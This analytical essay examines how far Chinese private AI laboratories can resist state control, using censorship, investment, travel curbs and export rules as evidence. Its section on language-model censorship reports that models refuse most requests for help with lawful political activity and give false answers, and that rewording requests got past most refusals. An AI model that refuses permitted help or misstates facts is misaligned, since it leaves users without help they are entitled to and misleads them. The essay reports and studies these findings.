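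Revenue is a poor measure of what a country loses when part of an AI company leaves. The businesses in the sale had produced more than 95% of Yandex's revenue, but Russia lost the rest to the Dutch parent, which renamed itself Nebius and set out to become a leading European supplier of computing for AI developers, according to Morgan Lewis' *YNV Announces Completion of the Divestment of its Russia-Based Businesses* (2024).

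### Steering laboratories without seizing them

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, applies this kind of reasoning to China's AI laboratories. It argues that the question of ownership distracts from what governments want, which is to decide who has access to a model, when a company may release it and what anyone may do with it. Beijing can already decide most of this through the usual instruments of capture and by allocating computing power, so it has less reason to seize a laboratory than Washington would. The essay calls Beijing's approach "state steering".

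The essay also argues that seizure would damage what the best laboratories depend on: elite engineers, contact with researchers abroad, commercial customers and enough freedom to try things. A nationalised laboratory might get more computing power from the state and still fall behind because its best people had left or it spent its time reporting to officials. As evidence that Beijing knows this, the essay cites policy documents that promise better pay for talented people, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. It predicts that the state will build a "strategic exoskeleton" of state computing centres, shared standards, model testing and government contracts around the laboratories, and leave the companies inside it formally independent.

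In the terms used here, the author thinks *G* is small and *S* is large. The case for a small *G* is stronger, because there is plenty of evidence that Chinese officials can direct private companies. The evidence for a large *S* is thinner, because governments promise to attract talent in all sorts of documents, and the essay doesn't estimate how many engineers would leave or where they could go. The travel curbs of 2026 suggest that officials are worried about losing engineers, but also that they have found an easier way to keep them than leaving the laboratories alone.

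The essay gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. A single laboratory or model becomes strategically indispensable while the company resists guidance, especially on military or security uses.
2. A serious accident or political incident occurs, such as a major cyberattack with the help of a Chinese model, or sensitive information spreading beyond the censors' control.
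3. A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
4. American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's. The author thinks this may be the most important condition.
5. The state loses control of computing power because laboratories use foreign data centres or foreign capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable.

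Most of these work by raising *G*. The clearest case is resistance from an indispensable laboratory, because the state needs a company that no longer obeys its orders. A war would also lower *F*, as it did with Yandex. All five can happen without the laboratory becoming easier to run, so a ruler might take over a laboratory knowing that he would damage it.

Even then, the author expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models, control over computing power, partnerships with state companies and direct instructions. Formal nationalisation would come only if these measures failed.

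The fourth condition is arguably close to being met. The essay describes how Anthropic, an American developer, kept its Mythos model from the general public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Beijing's measures in 2026 have so far looked like the gentler ones on the essay's list. Officials have restricted travel, proposed export controls and vetoed Meta's US$2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. These measures mildly support the steering argument, but they would look much the same if Beijing were taking over the laboratories gradually. The conditions are also so broad that almost any seizure would fit one of them in hindsight.

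Steering may not leave much pluralism either. In the United States, Anthropic told the military that it would not support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The author expects that no private Chinese laboratory could veto such uses. Those laboratories would still be free to decide how to build their models, which matters for safety but would not stop a ruler from using them.

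### State money in DeepSeek

Beijing has also started to buy into the laboratories. A state chip fund wanted to lead DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, though it had not publicly backed a language-model laboratory before, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada* (2026). Liang Wenfeng led the round instead, but the state still seems to have got better terms than anyone else. The other investors put their money into a holding company that Liang manages, got no votes and promised not to sell for five years. A state fund for the AI industry invested in DeepSeek directly, with votes and no such restriction on selling, according to a report described in stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*. Reuters could not confirm the report.

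The later round brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Liang controlled 89.5% of the company before either round, and he still holds just over two-thirds, the share of votes that Chinese company law requires for major decisions such as a merger or a charter change. If his votes match his shares, the state investors can't outvote him on anything, though one more round of similar size could change that.

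None of this amounts to a takeover, and state shareholders with a few per cent probably gain more information than control. A shareholder with votes can ask to see accounts and plans that officials might otherwise have to demand. The investment may even help Liang keep his researchers, since he originally sought investment partly to put a value on the company so that he could give them stock options.

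However, state money makes DeepSeek less dependent on private investors, which lowers *I*. A ruler who can replace frightened investors with his own funds has less reason to avoid frightening them. But he can't do this everywhere without drawbacks. A study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, summarised for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, finds that government venture funds increased early-stage investment but appeared to discourage people from starting companies, particularly in industries the state did not favour. A ruler who cared mainly about AGI, though, might accept fewer new companies in other industries.

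## Whether private firms carry out orders as state bodies do

A ruler who leaves a laboratory in private hands has to get what he wants from it by giving orders, which works only if the firm carries them out. It is hard to make the firm do so when its interests differ from the ruler's and its conduct is hard to observe. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the ruler as the principal and the firm as the agent.

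### When disobedience pays

Suppose a firm gains *b* by disobeying an order, officials find out with probability *p*, and they then impose a penalty *L*. The firm disobeys when

*b* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose a firm gains 10 by disobeying an order and faces a penalty of 40 if caught. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is 8, so the firm disobeys. At 30% the expected penalty is 12, so the firm obeys. The turning point is 25%, where the expected penalty equals the gain.

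The ruler can get more obedience by inspecting more or by threatening a worse penalty. Threats seem to take fewer resources than inspections, but they work only if they raise *L*, the penalty the firm expects, and a firm that the ruler needs may doubt that he would close it.

Ownership isn't a term in the formula, but it could affect every term. A private owner keeps the profits of disobedience, while the manager of a state body may gain only an easier life. If the manager's gain is 4 and the penalty is still 40, he obeys once the chance of detection passes 10%. But if the worst he faces is a transfer to a duller job, equivalent to a penalty of 16, that threshold returns to 25%. So the model can't predict whether private firms or state bodies disobey more.

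The model also assumes that the firm is able to obey. From outside, a firm with too few staff to carry out an order can look like one that has decided to ignore it.

### The orders that Weibo ignored

*The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) gives what seems to be the only figure for how often a Chinese private firm disobeys. Miller studied leaked internal documents from Sina Weibo, a microblogging service on which millions of Chinese people discussed public affairs. The government left most of the censoring to the company, Sina.

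The documents appear to be the logs described in *The business of censorship*, a report by the Committee to Protect Journalists. A former employee of Weibo's censorship department gave the group several hundred pages, covering most of the department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014. Each log contained the instructions for one shift. A government relations specialist at Sina received orders from officials, often through messaging apps, and passed them to managers, who instructed about 150 censors. Sina declined to verify the documents. RFA's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up* reports that at least three Weibo employees vouched for logs published by a former censor named Liu, though these may not be the same logs.

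Miller annotated the documents and found that Sina had disobeyed 16% of the government's directives. This figure depends on what counts as disobedience. Sina could delete a Weibo post, hide it from everyone except its author, or stop people from sharing it, and managers often chose the mildest measure they thought would do. Counting every mild response as disobedience would give a higher figure than counting only the orders Sina ignored.

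Miller attributes the disobedience to Sina's fear of censoring more strictly than Tencent, which then ran a competing microblog. The logs contain an example from January 2013, when journalists at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* accused a propaganda official of rewriting their new year editorial and took their complaint to Weibo. A purported directive from the Central Propaganda Department barred reporters and editors from discussing the editorial on any public platform. Weibo's managers told censors to remove attacks on the official but leave ordinary negative posts alone. The next day, the managers told censors not to be stricter than Tencent. A few days later, they asked for calls for protest to be hidden, but added, "Do not overkill."

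In the model, *b* represents the users Weibo would otherwise have lost to Tencent. *L* could be very large. Fanfou, an earlier microblog, was offline for 16 months in 2009–10 after its users posted about riots in Xinjiang. Weibo seems to have taken more care when officials were more likely to be watching. After an attack on a police station in Xinjiang in 2011, managers ordered censors to remove critical posts "resolutely" and warned them that the police were watching.

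Miller retrieved censored posts from databases of hundreds of millions of Weibo posts and measured how well the company's censors had performed across a range of events. He also found that divisions within the government made the problem worse. CPJ's source said that the internet regulator had the highest authority over Weibo, but that even the agriculture ministry could order it to take posts down. Ignoring an order from a minor ministry isn't the same as defying the country's leaders and presumably carries a smaller penalty, so the 16% may overstate how often Weibo disobeyed anyone who could seriously hurt it.

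Some of the failures may have been unintentional. In CPJ's *Read and delete* (2016), a former Weibo censor said the list of sensitive words kept growing, which increased the workload and lowered the quality of censorship. The department planned to automate more of the work but found that people were cheaper.

*Delegated Censorship* offers another explanation for uneven censorship. It draws on interviews with officials and a record of which articles disappeared from an online political publication created for the study. It argues that the state delegates censorship to private companies and varies its scrutiny according to the timing, the target and the stage of publication, partly to save money. If this is right, much of what looks like disobedience could be leniency that the state intended. This explains loose general rules better than ignored directives, because an official who doesn't mind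 a post has no need to order its removal. But he might send the order to protect himself and not care much whether the company complies.

Miller's explanation depends more on competition than on private ownership. If Weibo had been a private monopoly, it would have had much less reason to be lenient, since its users would have had no rival service to switch to. Two state-owned microblogs whose managers depended on attracting users might have behaved much as Weibo and Tencent did. Private owners probably care more about losing users, but the study includes no state-owned platform for comparison.

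The leniency let people talk somewhat more freely, but it didn't win the dispute at *Southern Weekly*. The propaganda official was later promoted to a national post, and three people who had protested outside the newspaper went to prison. CPJ's source took a greater risk than his managers had by telling outsiders how the censorship worked.

### What has changed since 2014

Miller's paper was still a working paper in the London School of Economics' repository in 2024, so it has apparently not gone through peer review. The documents are also more than a decade old, and several of the numbers in the model have probably changed since.

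Tencent closed its microblog in 2020, removing the competitor that Sina had worried about most. A state fund has since taken a golden share in Weibo, and the crackdown on technology platforms gave every company a better idea of how it might be punished for disobeying. So disobedience should now be rarer, although nobody seems to have comparable documents from recent years.

Censorship has also become a business. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) describes how censorship went from a part-time duty to full-time professional work over seven years. Companies can now hire outside censors from staffing firms or buy censorship services from state-owned media agencies. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) argues that party committees and government agencies pay private firms hundreds of millions of dollars a year to watch the internet and manage opinion. Weibo lost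 users when it censored more, but these contractors sell censorship and may lose a customer if they miss a troublesome post. Paying for obedience lowers *b*, so the state needs fewer inspections and threats.

### The credit data that Alibaba and Tencent kept

Weibo mostly disobeyed quietly, but affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent reportedly refused the central bank directly. In 2018 the bank set up Baihang, a company meant to collect data from many lenders on people's borrowing. An industry association held 36%, and eight private firms, including Alibaba's and Tencent's credit-scoring businesses, held 8% each, according to Caixin Global's *Launch of Unified Platform Boots Private Firms From Personal Credit Business* (2018). The eight firms also had to move their own personal credit-rating work into Baihang.

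Alibaba and Tencent withheld user data from Baihang, a state-backed credit company, while more than 700 other companies supplied theirs. The central bank had hoped that making the firms shareholders would ensure a smooth handover, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba refuse to disclose user data to state-backed credit company* (2019). Baihang wanted names, identity numbers, phone numbers and histories of loans and repayments, an employee said in a report by PYMNTS. All of these accounts of the refusal come from one *Financial Times* article, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the project, as the excerpt in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2019) shows.

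An open refusal is certain to be noticed, so *p* was 1, and the firms must have expected a penalty smaller than the value of their data. They were right for more than a year, until the authorities halted Ant's listing in November 2020. In January 2021 regulators were planning to make Ant, Tencent and JD.com hand over their loan data, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2021). Later that year Ant's consumer credit service, Huabei, joined the central bank's own credit registry. The stated purpose was to prevent fraud and excessive borrowing, so the government may also have come to want the data more.

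The central bank later ordered more than a dozen firms, including Tencent and Meituan, to share data such as shopping records and travel histories with Baihang and a second state-backed company by early December, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*. Some of the firms pushed back again, as China Banking News also reported, and it is unclear how fully they complied.

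This is better evidence of residual pluralism than the contracts Cheng and Lim found, in which the state withheld its data from companies. Here, for two or three years, the companies withheld at least some of the information that the state wanted. But they were protecting a commercial asset, and the order came from the central bank over a matter hardly vital to the regime. Smaller lenders may have complied because they were easier to punish, or because their data was worth less to them.

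### When disobedience helps the ruler

A company that ignores some orders can still be very useful to the police. Weibo's censors hid posts and also reported users to the authorities. They chose whom to report more by the user's influence than by the subject of the post. They often did not report a post about a strike or a political dissident unless it spread widely or came from somebody with many followers. A report could lead to a visit from the police or an attempt to win the user over. So Weibo could be lenient to ordinary users while helping the state find the people who worried officials most.

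The posts that Weibo left up were also useful. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu analysed 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found about 2.5 million about protests and 5.3 million about corruption. They compared these posts with roughly 600 large protests, strikes and other collective events, and with 200 corruption cases against senior officials. The posts predicted the events a day ahead and corruption charges a year ahead, while newspaper coverage predicted neither.

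A central government that can't trust its local officials' reports has good reason to want this information. According to Qin and colleagues, local politicians may use their own internet police to suppress bad news about their areas, even when the central government would tolerate or welcome it. Weibo might therefore help the central government by ignoring a city's order to delete complaints about its mayor. Miller's 16% doesn't distinguish disobedience that helped the central government from disobedience that hurt it.

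Weibo probably helped both protesters and rulers. Qin and colleagues compared places where Weibo caught on at different times and found that heavier use went with more strikes and protests, but not with more large-scale conflicts. Places that took up Weibo early may have differed in other ways, so Weibo may not have caused the difference. Predicting protests is also easier for researchers who already know which ones took place than for police who have to sort real warnings from false ones. Still, a ruler could accept a few more strikes to learn which officials were stealing.

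Tolerating disobedience for the sake of information only makes sense if someone can see the firm disobeying. Anyone could read the posts that Weibo left up, but if an AI laboratory secretly skipped an order to test its model for dangerous abilities, the ruler would learn nothing.

### The silence of Chinese AI executives

Chinese AI executives almost never argue with their government in public. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) contrasts them with their American counterparts, who publish proposals for industrial policy and predict the end of work. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. Whenever anyone asks Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, why he builds humanoid robots, he says that it makes money.

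The author, Yaqiu Wang, also wrote CPJ's report on the Weibo logs. She thinks executives learned to keep quiet from what happened to others. Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view for five years after he criticised regulators, and the authorities barred executives of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta. She accepts that China allows some criticism of AI, such as complaints about scams and job losses, especially if people present their complaints as support for responsible government.

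However, a firm's silence is weak evidence that it obeys. A firm that disobeys has good reason not to mention it, and Weibo didn't announce that it was ignoring directives. Public criticism is the one form of resistance that officials are certain to notice, so under the model it should disappear first. Baidu seems to have understood this in 2023, when it lobbied quietly against the draft rules on generative AI. Some executives may also be silent because they agree with a government that wants their industry to grow.

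The silence is stronger evidence about whether laboratory heads would disclose a dangerous order from the ruler. If they won't criticise a regulation, it is hard to imagine them making such an order public. Private ownership doesn't seem to make people bolder about speaking out. Lao Dongyan, one of the few prominent critics of AI surveillance in China, is a law professor at Tsinghua, a state university. She objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and more recently to a national internet identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

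### Censorship in language models

Chinese developers have to censor their models much as Weibo had to censor its users, and several recent studies compare how strictly they do it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They came in sets of three that were identical except for the place, which was in China, in a foreign democracy or invented. All four Chinese models came from private companies:

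| Model | Developer | Share of requests about China refused |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 70.8% |

On average, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% of those about foreign countries and 28.5% of those about invented places, so general caution about politics doesn't fully explain their refusals. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada but recommended official channels when the request involved Chinese cities. American models also refused requests about China more often than other requests, though far less often than the Chinese models did.

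The Chinese models refused more often when a request involved organising people, even in support of the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without asking for help organising anyone. Weibo's managers had told staff to leave ordinary negative posts alone, so these developers seem stricter than Weibo was.

The model offers a possible explanation. Weibo carried around 100 million posts a day in 2011, too many for officials to check them all, but a regulator can check a chatbot by asking it a list of questions, and AI may make even that easier. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, developers of public services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Regulators then audit the models' answers to political questions. During a campaign in 2025, they had companies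 change their models, and BaiChuan, a Chinese developer, stopped using questionable sources of data. With *p* this high, a developer gains little by being more lenient than its competitors, especially since most users want help with work or homework and rarely ask about Tiananmen.

Chinese developers' models still differ considerably in how much they censor. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu AI's ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Timing explains part of the spread, because the ChatGLM version came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, while the DeepSeek model was from 2025. Refusal is also only one form of censorship. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate,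 compared with 8% of BaiChuan's, and one Chinese model described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

*R1dacted* (2025) found a much larger gap. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts used to examine censorship in DeepSeek's R1. Prompts meant for R1 will naturally make R1 look stricter, but the result still suggests that a large private company could release a fairly uncensored model in early 2025. The 70.8% refusal rate of Alibaba's newer model could mean that the company has become stricter, or only that requests to organise a petition are more sensitive than questions about history.

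Some firms may comply only where officials check. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to compare DeepSeek's own version of R1 with one that Amazon hosts. Only DeepSeek's version differed markedly from a group of mostly Western models. But *R1dacted* found censorship in R1 itself, so DeepSeek had not confined it to its own service. Liu and colleagues report preliminary results from a separate test, in which rewording a request got past 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English. Developers may be doing just enough to pass an inspection, or they may not know how to make refusals more robust.

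However, officials can easily check whether a firm has obeyed a censorship order, which would not be true of many orders to an AGI laboratory. An official can see within seconds whether a chatbot will discuss Tiananmen, but might take months to discover that engineers had worked half-heartedly on a surveillance tool or that managers had rushed a safety test. The studies of censorship therefore probably overstate how obedient a laboratory would be in its less visible work.

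### Whether state bodies disobey as often

Whether Miller's 16% disobedience rate is evidence that ownership matters depends on how often state bodies disobey comparable directives, which nobody seems to have measured. It would be good evidence if state bodies disobeyed 2% of them, but no evidence if they also disobeyed 16%.

State companies do disobey. Most of those in Milhaupt and Zheng's account ignored the order to leave the property business for almost three years. This doesn't mean that state companies are more disobedient than Weibo, because the property order was a single costly demand, whereas Weibo received a stream of small ones, most of which it could satisfy by hiding some posts. Weibo's parent could also be slow to carry out costly orders. In 2012 the authorities told microblogs to make users register under their real names, and three years later the microblogs had still not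 fully complied, according to Qin and colleagues.

In the *Southern Weekly* dispute, the boldest resistance came from two newspapers that belonged to the party-state. Some *Southern Weekly* journalists went on strike, and the publisher of the *Beijing News* threatened to resign when officials pressed him to reprint an editorial attacking those journalists. Managers at Weibo, a private company, ordered their staff to suppress the news of his threat completely. The journalists had professional reasons to resist that the managers lacked, which suggests that what people think their job is may matter as much as who owns the organisation.

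A ruler can try to avoid such trouble by appointing loyalists to run state bodies. Egorov and Sonin (2026) survey research on why dictators do this even for posts that require competence. In the model they describe, a loyalist gains less from disobeying, but he may also fail to carry out orders he intends to obey. If a ruler wants AGI, a state laboratory might therefore refuse his orders less often than a private one would, but fail to carry them out more often.

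The closest comparison in AI is between two Russian models, GigaChat from state-controlled Sberbank and YandexGPT from privately owned Yandex. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested both with questions about political figures, and both refused very often in Russian. This fits the view that ownership makes no difference to orders that are easy to check. But this is only one pair of models, and some refusals happened because a model did not know who the person was. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, and Russian censorship is a poor explanation for that.

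A better test would compare how a state-owned website and a private one, competing for the same users, responded to the same directive. If the private site disobeyed more, its ownership would be the likely reason. Even then, the result would apply mainly to routine orders. Weibo's managers obeyed most over Xinjiang, when they knew the police were watching, and a ruler would probably watch an AGI laboratory at least as closely.

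## How long foreign ties last and whom they serve

Chinese officials can watch a laboratory's offices in Hangzhou much more easily than its customers in Frankfurt or the servers it rents in South-East Asia. People who think private firms preserve some pluralism therefore rely heavily on those firms' foreign ties. Such ties could restrain a ruler through exit, disclosure or outside leverage (a foreigner's threat to withhold something the ruler needs).

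Private AI firms have several ties that state laboratories mostly lack:

- Foreign investors can refuse to put in more money, and a firm that sells shares abroad has to publish accounts.
- Offshore units, such as a holding company in the Cayman Islands or an office in Singapore, put cash, contracts and some staff under another country's courts. They are the usual first step towards leaving.
- Foreign customers can cancel. This hurts the firm, but it hurts the ruler only if he cares about the firm's income.
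- Suppliers of chips and rented computing power have more leverage, because a laboratory that loses them may not be able to train its next model on time.
- Published research shows outsiders roughly what a laboratory can do.
- Staff who can find work abroad can leave, and once they are out they can talk.

Some state bodies also share their AI work openly. Chinese state universities publish plenty of AI research, and the government institute in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models releases their weights for free. But foreigners can't buy a ministry's laboratory, and senior staff at state bodies have long been less free to travel than those at private firms.

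A foreign government that can cut off a laboratory's chips will use that leverage for its own reasons, which may have little to do with the interests of the people living under the ruler.

### Manus leaves China and comes back

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports for users. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and launched Manus in March 2025. That summer it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It wanted to avoid American rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, so the founders don't seem to have been fleeing Beijing when they began the move.

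In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for about US$2 billion. The Chinese authorities opened an investigation and barred two of the three co-founders from leaving China. Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus* (2026) dates the exit ban to March 2026. In April the state planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the companies to undo the sale. The agency announced this decision itself, but the evidence for the exit ban comes from press reports.

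Undoing the sale was awkward because early investors, including Tencent, had already been paid. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product, while the founders sought US$1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had generated since the sale, to satisfy regulators it did not name. By early September the founders were running Manus independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

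On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than US$500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent and two other earlier investors joined it, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The company did not disclose its valuation. Bloomberg had reported that the round might value it at US$4 billion, twice what Meta paid, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*.

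The founders had moved their company out of China, but the state could still reach them. Meta also had reason to comply, because advertisers in China supplied about a tenth of its revenue in 2024, which gave Beijing leverage over it. People who hope that foreign ties will restrain a ruler usually expect the foreign partner to have leverage over the ruler.

The founders still run Manus and may be richer on paper than before, and Beijing got what it wanted without taking over the company. But the founders lost the option of leaving, probably their best source of bargaining power, and have promised to build products for the Chinese market.

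Other founders drew different lessons. Some companies that hoped to list their shares in China moved their holding companies there from places like the Cayman Islands, presumably to please the authorities. Other founders still leave China, but earlier and more quietly. According to Hindustan Times, some arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, and more firms now have a mix of Chinese and foreign founders. Leaving is therefore still possible mainly for people who don't yet have anything Beijing wants. A laboratory close to building AGI would find it much harder to leave than Manus did.

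### New controls on people and models

In 2026 Beijing extended its control to people and models that had not yet left the country. Some of these measures are official acts, while others are publicly known only through unnamed sources.

| 2026 | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Order to undo the sale of Manus | Official decision |
| May | Approval for foreign travel by leading staff at private AI firms | Unnamed sources |
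| June | Tighter control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data | Official rules |
| July | Talks on limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models | Unnamed sources |
| September | Exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to technological security | Official rules |
| September | Travel approval for some executives' spouses and children | Unnamed sources |
| September | Inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | Unnamed sources |
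| October | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Official draft |
| October | Registration before exporting those technologies | Official requirement, in force |

China's travel curbs now extend to family, the tie that matters most in whether people leave. Some private engineers had long had to report their foreign trips, which is less restrictive than needing permission. In September the curbs reached close relatives of certain AI and chip executives, and these relatives now need approval even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Officials reportedly plan to add more people to the list. Restricting relatives makes most sense if officials worry that people they let out won't come back, since an executive whose children are in Beijing probably will. The curbs could also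 backfire. The Straits Times points out that engineers who want an international career may go abroad while they are too junior for anyone to stop them.

In July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether open or closed, three people told Reuters (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). One of them said officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund start-ups. The scope of the limits was still under discussion, and they might have applied only to future models.

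The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot began with a 154-page report that Anthropic, an American company, published on 10 September. The report alleged that both companies had sent their customers' conversations to Anthropic's Claude models and used Claude's answers as training data. Anthropic counted more than 23 million such requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some contained names, email addresses and company information. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator then opened an investigation. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that the regulator sent officials to both companies' offices to interview executives and staff, and that Beijing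 feared military and police information had reached the United States.

If the allegations are true, the two laboratories kept something important from their own government, which is a kind of residual pluralism. But they also kept it from their users, and the disclosure mainly helped the regulator. Instead of exposing the ruler, as people who value disclosure usually hope it will, a foreign company told him something about the firms that his own officials apparently hadn't noticed.

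### The October export rules

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of exports that are banned or need a licence. The draft would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans cover certain tools for cyberattacks, and models trained on "core data", a legal category for the country's most sensitive information. Licences would apply to the weights, source code and training methods of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

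- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary sums that computers do.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, another name for weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or amount of use.

No released Chinese model seems to meet the first condition. The largest took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But four already exceed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Alibaba plans models with between five and ten trillion. Building a slightly smaller model to stay under the limit might not help a developer, because the ranking condition doesn't specify whose ranking counts and is loose enough for officials to apply it to almost any successful model.

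The draft makes generous exceptions for foreigners' use of models through websites and apps and for technology that is already public. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the ministry also offers streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source releases. These terms are milder than the July talks suggested. Companies may have lobbied successfully, as they did over the 2023 rules on generative AI, or the July sources may have described options that officials never meant to adopt.

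The controls and their exceptions were still proposals in late 2026. Consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the measure as a proposal. The registration requirement, however, took effect on 16 October. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign control. The rule on foreign control would apply to another case like Manus, and ChinaTalk thinks a company could no longer avoid it by moving its legal home to Singapore. It is less clear which other activities require registration. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, calls the scope unsettled, although DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered their open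 releases.

Registration may matter more to a laboratory's independence than the proposed bans. An official who knows about a release beforehand can ask the company to wait, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with him will probably agree, even if he has not formally refused the release.

Developers seem to have adjusted before the controls became final. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, in November Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot scaled back their new models' ability to attack computer systems. Alibaba also had a commercial motive, because it can charge for a model that nobody can download. The developers may also have been worried about hackers. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had reported that attackers used a DeepSeek model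 against organisations in 14 countries. We can't tell from public evidence whether the developers acted from these motives or from obedience.

### Open weights after release

Beijing can block an investor or keep an engineer's passport, but it can do little about a file that people all over the world have copied. Released weights are the only foreign tie that keeps working without further cooperation from China. Published papers are nearly as durable, since nobody can withdraw an idea, but a reader who wants a working model has to repeat the training at great expense. The October draft reflects this by exempting technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the controls become final.

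Foreigners can also change the models they have copied. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about Tiananmen. Neither DeepSeek nor its regulator could have stopped this. Someone inside China with a copy and a powerful enough computer can also run the model privately, without the filters the law requires of public services.

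But having a copy of one model doesn't give people access to the next. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so people left with only K2 would have been two releases behind within a year. They could train it further, but usually without the original training data and code, or the team that knows how to use them.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs the computing power to run them. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, even if each parameter occupies only half a byte. Holding it in memory takes at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the users' text needs more memory still. A foreign company or university can manage this, but a dissident in Chengdu probably can't.

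Open weights keep the ruler from monopolizing a model that is already released, but he can still use it himself, usually with far more computing power than his critics have. They are also weak evidence that private ownership matters, because a state institute can release weights as easily as DeepSeek can. Private laboratories may have stronger reasons to release them, such as winning foreign users and attracting researchers, but Alibaba's decision in November suggests that these reasons can change quickly.

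### Computing power from abroad

Chips are the clearest case of outside leverage. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and many Chinese companies turned to renting computers abroad, especially in South-East Asia. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required a licence to rent large amounts of this computing power to Chinese companies.

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations who said that losing that access completely could stretch the usual six months between its major releases to 12 or more, and that computing capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Z.ai's next flagship model is also late, partly because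 American developers have got better at preventing distillation, in which others train on their models' answers.

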